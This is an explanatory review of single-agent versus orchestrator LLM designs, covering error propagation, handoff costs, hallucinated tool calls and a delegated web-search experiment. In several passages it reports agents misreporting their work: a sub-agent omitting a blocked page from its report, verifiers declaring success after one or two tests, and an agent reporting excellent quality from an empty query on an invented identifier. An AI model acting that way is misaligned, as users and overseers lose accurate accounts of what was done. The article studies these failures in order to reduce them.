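# Single-agent and orchestrator designs for LLM systems: where errors enter and how they spread

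## The two designs and where errors can enter

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it act. The model writes a request, such as to search the web or edit a file, the program carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing again. Developers arrange these systems in two main ways. In the single-agent design, one agent plans the task, makes every request and reads every result. In the orchestrator design, an orchestrator holds the user's task, splits it and hands the parts to sub-agents, which do the work and send back reports. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among the products that support the orchestrator design. Other sources call the orchestrator a main agent, manager or lead agent, and the sub-agents workers or executors.

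*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten et al., 2026) compares the designs on tasks small enough to follow by hand. One task asks for the release years of five books, including *The Hobbit*, *The Lord of the Rings* and *Katabasis*. A single agent searches for the books one after another, so when it reaches the fifth, the pages it fetched for the first four are still in its context. An orchestrator can instead give each book to a separate sub-agent, which starts afresh, searches, and returns only its final answer, so the orchestrator never sees the pages behind it. The orchestrator and sub-agents run on the same underlying model in this experiment, so the designs differ in what information each agent has.

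Each running copy of the model is a model instance, and its context is the text it can see when it produces its next output. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, for example web_search with a book title as its argument. The trace is the full record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and results. The single agent works through all five books in one context. The divided design has six contexts, and only short messages pass between them. In its documentation for developers who build agents on its Claude models, Anthropic spells out how narrow the channel is: a sub-agent normally gets nothing from the orchestrator's conversation except the text of its instruction, and only its final message goes back. (The exception is a "fork", a sub-agent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.)

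*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) formally describes any agent by four components, Φ = (I, C, T, M): an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. Its orchestrator has only two actions, Delegate(Φ), which creates a sub-agent with those components, and Finish(y), which ends the run with the answer y. Orchestrators in other systems keep some tools and can do part of the work themselves.

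An orchestrator often calls a sub-agent in the same way as any other tool. OpenAI's *Tools* page, part of the documentation for its agent-building kit, has examples of both. The function tool fetch_weather has a name, a description, a schema that fixes the form of its arguments, and code that takes a location and returns the weather. The tool translate_to_spanish is a whole agent wrapped as a tool, and by default it takes a single string of text. The function runs fixed code, but the wrapped agent is a second model instance that has to interpret the string, may make tool calls of its own, and composes its reply. A call with a missing argument breaks the schema and produces an error, but a fluent instruction to look for the wrong thing fits the schema, so the orchestrator gets an answer instead of an error. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends wrapping agents this way when the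 main agent should stay responsible for the final answer.

The split goes back to 2023 systems such as *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues) and *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues). HuggingGPT used ChatGPT to plan a task and pass the steps to specialised models, while ReWOO had a planner write the whole plan before any tool ran. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) classes both as "decoupled planning and execution", in contrast to designs in which one model alternates between reasoning and acting.

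### The path of one subtask

An error can enter the orchestrator design at seven points between the user's question and the answer, some of which also exist in a single agent.

1. The orchestrator's belief about the state, meaning whatever its output takes for granted about the world and the work so far. Asked about the book *The Calamity Club*, an orchestrator in Stojanovska and colleagues' experiment assumed that the title belonged to a film. A single agent can make the same mistake.
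2. The division of the task. The orchestrator may drop a book, or pack several into one request, which makes the sub-agent's job harder. A single agent also has to order its steps and can also skip one, but it sees every result and can change its plan after each.
3. The instruction. Here the false belief about *The Calamity Club* became a request for the "most notable film or short film" of that name. A single agent writes no instruction to anyone else.
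4. The sub-agent's reading of the instruction. *The Lord of the Rings* came out in three volumes over 1954 and 1955, so even a correct request for its release year has two readings. The user's earlier messages might settle the matter, but the sub-agent has not seen them. A single agent can misread the user, as an orchestrator can, but it has no second reading to get wrong.
5. The tool call. Poor search terms, the wrong page or a page that will not load can defeat either design.
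6. The report, which again only the divided design has. One sub-agent, sent to the World Bank's website for growth figures, could not open the page because the site bars automated visitors. It left this out of its report, and the orchestrator went on sending requests that met the same obstacle.
7. The orchestrator's use of the report. A sub-agent correctly gave 2016 for *A Gathering of Shadows*; the orchestrator held to 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong." A single agent can also set aside a good search result in favour of its memory, though it does so with the page in view.

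Published taxonomies of agent failure tend to use fewer stages. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme by Lu and colleagues with three: task planning, task execution and response generation. The longer list here is useful because the two designs differ in the messages between agents, which researchers have begun to measure separately.

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests only the instructions that a model writes for sub-agents. It gave 33 commercial models 110 scenarios, each with two to six sub-agent roles and a shuffled set of 7 to 13 pieces of information. The models had to work out which role needed which pieces, once by listing labels and once by writing the instructions. A response passed only if every role got everything it needed and nothing else. The average pass rate was 17.2%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 62.0%. On average,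 a response also gave about two pieces to roles that didn't need them. No sub-agent ran, so this strict standard counts a surplus piece as a failure even where it would have done no harm. An omission is harder to dismiss as harmless, since the sub-agent may have no other way to learn the fact.

Evidence suggests that errors can enter at the last step, when the orchestrator uses the reports it receives. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for orchestrators, used a language model to grade how well other models divided tasks, delegated the parts and combined the results. Combining the results consistently got the lowest grades, and weaker models tended to have the most trouble with it.

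An older comparison suggests that a split can also move errors from one point to another. Xu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs each of ReWOO and ReAct on questions that need several Wikipedia look-ups. In ReAct, one model alternates reasoning and tool calls. They found bad reasoning in 76 of the ReAct failures and 51 of the ReWOO failures. Eighteen ReAct runs and no ReWOO runs hit the context-length limit. But 11 ReWOO failures, compared with 3 for ReAct, came at the last step, where the model drew a wrong answer from sound plans and evidence. Some ReWOO plans also relied on information that a search did not return. For example, the planner assumed that a search would find a person's age, and a later step tried to extract an age that was not there. The runs used GPT-3.5, and the counts cover only failures, so they show the mix of errors but not how often each occurs across all runs.

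### What the extra messages cost

The instruction, the sub-agent's reading and the report are the three points that a single agent lacks. A small calculation with invented figures shows how much they can matter. Suppose a single agent does a subtask correctly 95% of the time. Suppose a sub-agent is exactly as good, and that the instruction, the reading and the report are each right 99% of the time. The divided design then gets the subtask right with probability

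0.99³ × 0.95 = 92.2%.

If the answer needs five subtasks, all of them correct, the chances are

single agent: 0.95⁵ = 77.4%
divided design: (0.99³ × 0.95)⁵ = 66.5%.

Three error rates of 1% together lower the success rate by almost three points. To match the single agent's 95%, the sub-agent needs a success rate p such that 0.99³ × p = 0.95, which gives p = 97.9%. Its error rate must therefore be 2.1%, less than half the single agent's 5%.

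The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that no agent recovers from one, but neither assumption is quite true. An orchestrator that mistakes all five titles for film titles makes five errors in one run, and when errors cluster like that, more runs are error-free than the multiplication predicts. A sub-agent may also find the right book despite a bad instruction, or the orchestrator may notice an odd year and ask again. However, the calculation leaves out bad divisions of the task and misused reports, which would lower the figure for the divided design.

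The divided design can catch up if better focus makes its sub-agents more accurate. At 98% per subtask it reaches 77.7% over five subtasks, level with the single agent, and at 99% it reaches 81.8%. It can also catch up if the single agent gets worse as its context fills. If the single agent's accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points with each book, from 95% on the first to 89% on the fifth, its total drops to 65.8%, slightly below the divided design's original 66.5%.

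A verifier, a component that accepts or rejects a result before anyone uses it, helps both designs. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a formula for one check followed by one retry. If a result is wrong with probability e, the verifier catches a share q of wrong results and never rejects a right one, and the retry is as good as the first attempt, then the remaining error is

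e(1 − q) + qe².

With q at 80% (also invented), the error per subtask in the divided design falls from 7.8% to 2.1%, and all five subtasks succeed 90.1% of the time. With the same verifier, the single agent reaches 94.1%, so its lead shrinks from eleven points to four. A verifier that compares the report only with the instruction will confirm the date of a film even when the user asked about a book. If it misses every faulty instruction, the divided design's success rate drops to 87.0%.

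Anchan and Sen work out the general case for a chain of agents in which each passes a summary to the next. They too multiply success probabilities and assume independent errors, but they let the error rate rise with the length of the context. Dividing the work pays once the accuracy that a single agent loses to its long context exceeds what the handoffs lose. If accuracy does not fall with context at all, the single agent never loses in their model, however long the task, a conclusion that other researchers reach from information theory. When the loss rises in a straight line, an agent per step starts to win at a depth of

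L* = ⌊2(h + λs) / (λk)⌋ + 1 steps,

where h is the loss per handoff (as a negative logarithm of the success probability), λ the added loss per token of context, k the tokens that each step adds and s the length of the summary. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. Their example is an agent that reconciles a ledger one transaction at a time. With h = 0.02 and other values that they chose as plausible, the crossover comes at 22 transactions. The three invented 99% figures above amount to h = 0.03, which would push it to 32.

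They also tested the model against real runs of gpt-oss-20b, a small open LLM. They predicted a crossover at 10 transactions from the measured context curve and handoff loss, and agents that handled five transactions each beat the single agent at 20, 50 and 100. They ran nothing shorter than 20, so they did not test the crossover itself, and one model on one task is limited evidence.

### Reasons for dividing the work

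Handoffs need a benefit to justify them, and the one the calculation captures most directly is a shorter context. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order while it diagnoses a fault. The look-up adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history to a single agent's context, whereas a sub-agent can read the history and return only the 50 to 100 tokens that matter. This works only if the orchestrator gives the sub-agent the right information and the sub-agent returns the right information. Ruan and colleagues tested three ways of briefing sub-agents on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants: with none of the orchestrator's history, all of it, or a selection. The selection did best overall. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the idea that an instruction can fail by including too much as well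 as too little.

Parallel work is the second attraction, but Anthropic gives differing accounts of whether it saves time. According to its developer documentation, independent subtasks finish in the time of the slowest one. Elsewhere, Anthropic says the main benefit is thoroughness and warns that systems with several agents often take longer overall because they do much more computation. It reports that they typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks.

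Sub-agents can also have specialised tools. A single agent with 20 or more tools often struggles to choose between them, according to Anthropic, while a sub-agent for each business system would need only about ten. A narrow tool set also limits damage, since a reviewer that can only read files cannot overwrite them. The orchestrator must then send each request to the right specialist, which is another way that dividing the work can go wrong.

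Some sub-agents can run on cheaper models. With Gemini 3 Flash as orchestrator, Ruan and colleagues replaced Gemini sub-agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 and cut the average cost of a GAIA task from $0.79 to $0.14, while accuracy fell from 80.0% to 67.9%. But a lower price per token does not guarantee a lower total cost. Ding and colleagues tested eight models and found that delegation generally raised costs. With delegation, most of the open-source models got better results and were more cost-efficient, while the closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, did worse on both measures.

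The last reason is independent checking. A verifier that runs a test suite needs the finished code and the criteria but little of the history, so it loses less at the handoff than most sub-agents do. Anthropic recommends the pattern but reports a common failure in which the verifier runs one or two tests, sees them pass and declares success. A fresh context may make a model better at catching errors than a check inside the original run, but this is still a guess. Anchan and Sen call the idea plausible and list it among the predictions to test.

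## Errors inside a single agent

A single agent can act on false information even though it exchanges no instructions or reports with other agents. It may build on a wrong result from its own earlier work, a problem researchers have isolated with simple arithmetic. It may also try to open a file that does not exist, which researchers have isolated with coding agents.

### A running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how long a model can carry out a task without having to plan or recall anything. They gave it a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. At each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their values and replies with the total so far. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge, so any error must come from carrying out the steps.

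Their prompt explains the task with a smaller dictionary, in which apple is 5, banana 0, cherry 7, grape −4, kiwi 2 and mango −1. The table shows three turns of two words each, and its last column shows an invented run with one mistake.

| Turn | Words | Change | Correct total | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple, banana | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | cherry, grape | +3 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | kiwi, mango | +1 | 9 | 8 |

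Step accuracy looks only at the change from one total to the next. It therefore counts turn 3 of the faulty run as correct, because the model added 1 as it should. Task accuracy requires a run without any mistake, so this run has failed from turn 2 onwards. (When a turn has several words, the paper speaks of turn accuracy, but its main experiment uses one word per turn and the two coincide.)

If every step succeeds with the same probability p, and the model never repairs an error, half of all runs are still free of mistakes after

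H = ln 0.5 / ln p steps.

If errors at each step are independent, an agent with 99% step accuracy has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* calls the diminishing returns an illusion because a gain of less than one percentage point in step accuracy can let an agent complete a task ten times longer.

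Real models did worse than the formula suggests. Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns, whereas a model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have stayed above 50% for more than four times as long. Larger models sustained the task for more turns, but accuracy on individual turns still declined during the run. The models could look up a number or add two numbers almost perfectly over long runs, but had trouble when they also had to maintain the running total.

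### A model's own errors in its context

The decline might come from the length of the context alone, or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, wrong at a rate they chose, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, accuracy was still lower than at the start, so length alone does reduce it. This drop was smaller in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy dropped further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a model learns to produce a likely continuation of its context, and after many wrong answers another wrong answer is likely.

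Reasoning removed the effect in this task. At turn 100, Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer were equally accurate whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to complete tasks instead of continuing text. Another is that the software removes old reasoning from the context, so each turn is less affected by earlier ones. However, a correct addition to a wrong total counts as correct under this measure, so stable accuracy does not mean that the models fixed the total.

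Reasoning also let models do far more within one turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add up the values of more than six words without reasoning. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words with reasoning, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, both with at least 80% accuracy. These models are from 2025, and current ones would probably manage more.

Other remedies helped less. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 early on, but the checks filled its context sooner, and Qwen3's reasoning models made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better than rechecking. This remedy suits the running sum unusually well because the latest total contains everything the next step needs, whereas a coding agent may need a detail from 40 steps ago.

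An agent that works out each total from the previous one can carry an error forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger without reasoning, numbering each record as it went. Without interference, the model made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one count in the model's past output by 10. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. The model was adding 1 correctly each time, so its step accuracy on the count would look excellent even though the task had already failed. This is the simplest form of error propagation, and it differs from self-conditioning, in which old errors make new ones more frequent.

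When Serval put the correct count before every message, all 20 runs returned to that count, usually after one step. The reminder came from a program that had the right answer. An agent can get a similar reminder by rereading the actual state of a file or database, and an orchestrator can put that state into a sub-agent's instruction. But if the orchestrator has the wrong number, a fresh context does not protect the sub-agent from it.

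It is less certain how far these results apply to ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated traces of failed runs from three benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating or building on earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, which consists of household tasks in text form. They concede that judging whether a step was correct is subjective on such tasks.

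Reasoning prevented self-conditioning in the running-sum task, but it does not always protect models from errors in their context. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave reasoning models a mathematics problem with a wrong solution and told them to check the solution before writing their own. On 13 hard problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy fell from 54.8% to 31.3% for Qwen3-32B and from 51.9% to 18.8% for GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-5 lost much less, falling from 87.5% to 81.7%. Open models still did substantially worse on most tests even when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong. On a number puzzle, where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, the new attempts resembled the failed draft more than attempts made from scratch did. Reasoning may have helped less here because a full draft gives models a method to imitate,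 while the running sum leaves only totals in the context.

A model sometimes repeats an earlier wrong answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open models on multiple-choice science questions with earlier mistakes in the context, and more than 75% of the models' wrong choices matched one of those mistakes.

### Kinds of hallucinated tool call

An agent can also start from a false belief about its tools or surroundings with no earlier mistake in its context. Researchers call the result a hallucinated tool call. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes selecting a tool that is irrelevant or does not exist from calling a suitable tool with wrong, missing or made-up parameters.

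*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) tests tool selection with requests that no available tool can fulfil. In the first test, the model has no tools and is asked, for example, for the current time in Park Forest Village. It fails if it invents a function such as get_current_time, sometimes along with the function's output. In the second test, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both tests is to say that the necessary tool is missing.

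Lin and colleagues list several causes, including poor documentation and tools that change after the model's training. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a change by replacing the correct tool in the model's visible list with an equivalent one under a different name. Among four recent strong models, the rate of wrong selections rose from 3.9–8.6% to 19.6–31.4%. They also asked six models to make calls with no tool list. On average, each model used the same tool name in 61% to 78% of its ten attempts at a request. The stronger this habit was, the more often the model chose wrongly when the list offered something else. So even a single agent with all the information in its context may act on what it learned in training instead.

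In many other bad calls by coding agents, the tool is real and the arguments look normal, but they refer to a file, module or function that does not exist.

### Checking a call before it runs

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) counted invalid tool calls in 4,398 traces of SWE-agent, an agent that fixes bugs in Python projects. Of 120,801 calls, 9,595 (about 8%) were invalid. At least one invalid call occurred in 46.6% of the failed runs and 32.3% of the successful ones. Wrong paths and other file-system errors made up 43% of the invalid calls, and missing Python modules or names made up another 42%.

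These mistakes have something useful in common, which is that a program can often detect them without running the call. Shan and colleagues write φ(a) for the set of facts that an action a takes for granted, and s for the state of the workspace just before it. The false assumptions are then

H(a, s) = {p in φ(a) : p is false in s},

and the call is invalid if this set contains anything.

StateMirror is a checker that sits between the model and the workspace. Suppose the agent tries to run a script containing the line "from dvc import DVC". StateMirror converts the command to a standard form, reads any Python script the command would run, and parses the code. It extracts the assumptions that a package called dvc exists and that the package provides something called DVC. It then inspects the live workspace without changing it, finds the package but no DVC, and returns a warning that identifies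 the missing name. In blocking mode, the agent must then propose another action. If StateMirror cannot determine whether an assumption holds, it allows the call.

Shan and colleagues first let StateMirror log warnings without blocking anything, on 385 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. It audited 3,829 actions and gave 50 warnings, 46 of which were followed at once by a failure that confirmed them. They then reran the 49 tasks concerned with blocking switched on. The same kind of invalid call came up in 46 cases that they could evaluate, and the agent's first replacement worked in 45. (The two 46s come from separate runs and match by coincidence.)

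A separate test on 79 tasks had a lower repair rate, with 66 of 78 first replacements running without error. Blocking cut the agent's time by 15.8% and its tokens by 11.8%, but the agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks with or without the block. Ordinary error messages were evidently enough for it to solve as many tasks without the block.

StateMirror's check also misses many errors within its scope. Of 1,401 labelled invalid actions, it caught 1,011, or 72%, and it raised 64 false alarms on 1,107 valid ones. Most misses involved assumptions that it failed to extract, such as a file name inside a call to a Python library. Still, it beat the best of three LLM judges, which caught 749 and raised 330 false alarms. That judge took a median of 18 seconds per action, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the check.

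### Valid calls that serve the wrong goal

Even a perfect version of this check would miss an edit to the wrong file if that file exists. It would also miss a test unrelated to the bug, or a web search for a film when the user asked about a book. Shan and colleagues exclude such errors from their definition because the calls run successfully even though the task fails.

An incident in *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) shows how a successful tool call can compound an error. An agent running on Qwen3-32B had tools for analysing factory data, and a user asked it about defects at a bonding station. The agent made up a plausible identifier for the station. The database query was valid but returned no rows because nothing matched the identifier. The agent took the empty result to mean that there had been no defects and reported excellent quality. In a controlled experiment with 72 tool calls,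 the model invented 43% of the identifiers. Checking identifiers against a list of real stations would catch the invented ones, but not a real identifier for the wrong station.

Success messages can hide errors in the same way. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark in which agents fill in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. The agent declared itself finished in 1,074 runs, and in 393 of those the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed as set. The confirmation was accurate, because the tool had stored exactly what the agent asked for.

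### What the agent does with an error message

When a call fails, a single agent has the call, the error and the reasons for the attempt in one context. This is an advantage over an orchestrator that may receive only a report of the failure, or nothing at all. Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes that began with an invalid command. In about 70% of them, the agent got a corrected version to run, after a median of 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. In the rest, it never got a corrected version to run, continued for a median of 18 more steps and failed the task.

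Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) point out in *Same Error, Different Recovery* that the right response depends on the error. After a dropped connection, the agent may only need to repeat the call. If an argument is empty, the agent needs to correct it, and if the call is refused for lack of permission, the agent should stop and tell the user. Models often choose badly. After a temporary failure, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never did.

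Woo and colleagues improved recovery from failed tool calls by leaving the failed call in the context and adding a message that restated the error and advised what to do. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberate tool failures, this raised success on visible errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for those with 32 to 70 billion. They found no measurable gain on a second benchmark, which also included silent data corruption.

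Very small models have the opposite problem and repeat calls that cannot work. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave models with at most 1.7 billion parameters a choice of four actions. Once the context contained a failed call and its error message, the probability of making the same call again rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the increase remained when a neutral reply replaced the error message, so the models were mainly copying the text of the call. Deleting the failed attempt did not help, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. Gumaan's results suggest that copying weakens as models get larger, and today's leading models are much larger than those tested.

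Pakhomov and colleagues used stronger models to test directly whether an agent does better when it can see its errors. They stopped 319 runs of the grid task two-thirds of the way through, at points where the agent had already entered a wrong value, then edited the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. With the history unedited, the new model got 50% of the next few entries right. Adding a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. In another version, they rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value all along, while the grid still held the wrong one. The score fell to 44%. The truthful note also included a statement that work remained, so its accuracy may not be the only reason it helped.

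They found a similar pattern in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, when they altered the message that follows a database change. When the change had not taken effect, reporting success instead of failure cut task success from 45% to 28%. When it had taken effect, reporting failure instead of success cut task success from 49% to 38%. Claude Sonnet 5 often responded to the false failure message by making the change again. In tasks where the change added a database row, it added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after the truthful message.

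A long context full of failed attempts therefore does harm beyond any accuracy the agent loses when many tasks share one context. But a summary that leaves out an uncorrected error can do more harm. When a sub-agent reports "done" after a failed change, its orchestrator is in much the same position as the models that read a false success message, but it may lack the tools to check.

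## Web search by delegation

An orchestrator that receives only a sub-agent's final message may not notice that a database change failed or that the sub-agent searched the web for the wrong thing. Stojanovska and colleagues measured the effect of delegating searches by giving the same models the same factual questions, sometimes with their own search tools and sometimes with sub-agents to do the searching.

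### The experiment

Each model answered the questions in four set-ups:

- No tools: the model answers from memory.
- Single agent: the model can search Google and open web pages.
- Forced delegation: an orchestrator without search tools must hand every part of the question to sub-agents that have them.
- Optional delegation: the orchestrator may answer a part itself if it knows the answer, and delegates the rest.

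In both delegated set-ups, only the instruction and the final answer pass between the agents, so the orchestrator is asked in the system prompt to make every subtask self-contained.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. All four date from 2025, and stronger models have since appeared. The questions covered four kinds of fact, each in an older and a recent version.

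| Facts requested | Items per question | Older facts | Recent facts | Questions (older / recent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release years of books | 5 | 2014–2019 | 2026 | 120 / 20 |
| Ages of Nobel laureates at the award | 1–3 | 2014–2019 | 2025–2026 | 34 / 12 |
| Countries' GDP growth | 4 | 2019 | 2025 | 30 / 30 |
| Launch years of award-winning products | 4 | 2021 | 2026 | 30 / 30 |

The older facts predate every model's knowledge cutoff, the point where its training data ends, and the recent ones became available after it. An orchestrator writes its first instructions before any agent has searched, so it may be able to draw on training data about a book from 2016 but not about one from 2026.

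Accuracy is the share of items a model gets right in each question, averaged across questions. A growth rate counts as right if it is within 0.1 percentage points of the World Bank's figure.

The task should suit delegation, since an agent can research one country's growth without knowing about another's. The call limits also favour delegation. For a question with n items, the single agent may run 2n searches and open 3n pages. The orchestrator may call sub-agents 2n times, and each call allows two searches and three pages. For a question about five books, the single agent therefore has 10 searches and 15 pages, while the sub-agents together have up to 20 searches and 30 pages. If delegation still does worse, a shortage of searches is unlikely to be the reason.

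### Accuracy on older and recent facts

The table gives the averages over all four models and all four kinds of fact.

| Set-up | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation did as well as the single agent on older facts but fell nine points behind on recent ones. The single agent's own score dropped only two points from older to recent facts, so it evidently could find most of the recent ones. Across 32 comparisons (four models, four kinds of fact and two periods), forced delegation did worse than the single agent in 21, better in 10 and equally well in one. Optional delegation did worse in 22, better in 7 and equally well in 3.

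GPT-5 was the strongest single agent but had the largest losses from delegation. On the 2025 growth figures, its accuracy fell from 0.89 to 0.43 with optional delegation and to 0.35 with forced delegation. It scored 0.98 on the 2019 figures with forced delegation, so it could split the question and combine the answers. Forced delegation also lowered its accuracy on recent books from 0.91 to 0.60. Its two losses under forced delegation account for more than half of that design's average deficit on recent facts. Across the other 14 combinations of model and fact, the average loss was only about four points.

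Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance, because there were only 20 questions about recent books and 12 about recent Nobel prizes. The drop on growth figures is too large to be due to chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.79 to 0.98 for the single agent and 0.25 to 0.45 for forced delegation.

Qwen is the main counterexample. It did better with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons, gaining 25 points on recent products and rising from 0.82 to a perfect score on older Nobel questions. As a single agent, Qwen scored only 0.39 on recent growth figures and 0.28 on recent Nobel prizes, and it searched and opened pages less than the other models. Forced delegation may have helped by making it work on each item separately, though the experiment does not test this. Claude also gained a little on growth figures, from 0.68 to 0.73 for 2025.

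Optional delegation lets the orchestrator skip a handoff it doesn't need, but orchestrators with this option answered 21% of items from memory and were sometimes wrong. For example, when asked about *The Room on Rue Amélie*, gpt-oss-120b recalled the wrong author and gave 2021 as the year. When it had to delegate, it got the correct year, 2018.

### How a novel became a song

*The Night We Met* is a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez and a 2015 song by the band Lord Huron. GPT-5's training data ends in September 2024, so it could include the song but not the novel. When the title appeared in a list of books, GPT-5 sent a sub-agent an instruction to find the release year of "the song 'The Night We Met' by Lord Huron". The sub-agent followed the instruction correctly and returned 2015, but the user needed the release year of the novel.

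Nothing in this exchange looks like an error. The instruction is clear and self-contained, as the system prompt required, and names the artist. The report matches GPT-5's existing belief about the title, which gave it no reason to doubt the report. A verifier that compared the year with the instruction would also have approved it.

The user asked for the release year of "each of the following" and listed the titles without calling them books, which left some room for the mistake. A reader might infer from the other four titles that all five are books, but in a recent question those titles are also from 2026, so GPT-5 wouldn't know them either. A single agent can learn from its first search that one title is a new novel, which gives it good reason to look for novels in the rest of the list. An orchestrator that writes its instructions before any report comes back has to guess what kind of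 work the titles are.

GPT-5 mistook *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, for a film. The sub-agent had a chance to correct the mistake, because evidence of the novel turned up three times in its search results. But it did not have the user's question, and it kept to its instruction, which asked for a film or short film. It guessed 1913. The orchestrator had the question but never saw the evidence, and it gave the user that year.

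To find out how common such additions are, Stojanovska and colleagues had a language model compare the orchestrator's first instruction about each book with the user's question and list every detail the orchestrator had added. For single agents, they used the first search query instead. The most common additions were the type of work, such as "novel" or "film", and the author. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 named a type in up to 98% of its instructions about older books. The table shows how often the stated type was correct (a dash means there were none to grade).

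| Model | Single agent, older books | Single agent, recent books | Forced delegation, older books | Forced delegation, recent books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 63% | 93% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58% | 28% | 58% | 21% |
| Qwen3-30B | 82% | – | 69% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 0% | 64% | 0% |

GPT-5 almost always gave the right type for books that could have been in its training data and the wrong type for books that couldn't. The pattern was the same for book authors. Orchestrators added fewer authors for recent books, but every one they added was wrong. The models partly distinguished unfamiliar titles from familiar ones, since they added less about the unfamiliar ones, but most of what they added was false.

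Single agents also added false details, but less often and with milder consequences. When Claude worked alone, every type it stated for a recent book was wrong, though it may have stated only a few, and it still got 90% of the recent books right. When a single agent searches for a film and finds a novel, it has the guess, the user's list and the search result in one context, so it can drop the guess and search again.

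*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examined single search agents on hard research questions. For every model, the key information in more than half of the search queries first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. When a search did return evidence for the right answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. With all such evidence removed, six models answered an average of 6.2% of the questions in at least one of four attempts, compared with 26.1% when they had no search tool.

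*LiveBrowseComp* also includes new questions that depend on facts from the 90 days before it was built. Agents scored 25 to 40 points lower on these than on an older benchmark of the same kind. The drop is far larger than the two points Stojanovska and colleagues found for single agents, probably because the questions are so different. Finding a book's release year usually takes one look-up, whereas *LiveBrowseComp* includes only questions that three human testers each failed to solve within half an hour. Searching from false beliefs is therefore a weakness of the models themselves. Delegation makes it worse by passing the belief to an agent that cannot check it against the user's question.

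### Failures that reports leave out

Information can also be lost on the way back. Many websites refuse automated visitors and return error 403, "Forbidden". This happened in 13% of single agents' attempts to open a page, 17% with forced delegation and 20% with optional delegation. On the items affected, single agents got about 73% right, compared with 54% for forced and 52% for optional delegation. The gap was smaller on items where pages opened but contained no readable text. Single agents got 60% of those right, compared with 50% for forced and 45% for optional delegation.

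When a site refuses a single agent's request, the agent can identify the site and use another source. For example, the World Bank's site, which blocked the sub-agent described earlier, has growth figures for all four countries in one question. A single agent that is blocked while looking up the first country can use another source for the other three, whereas each new sub-agent starts without information about the earlier refusal.

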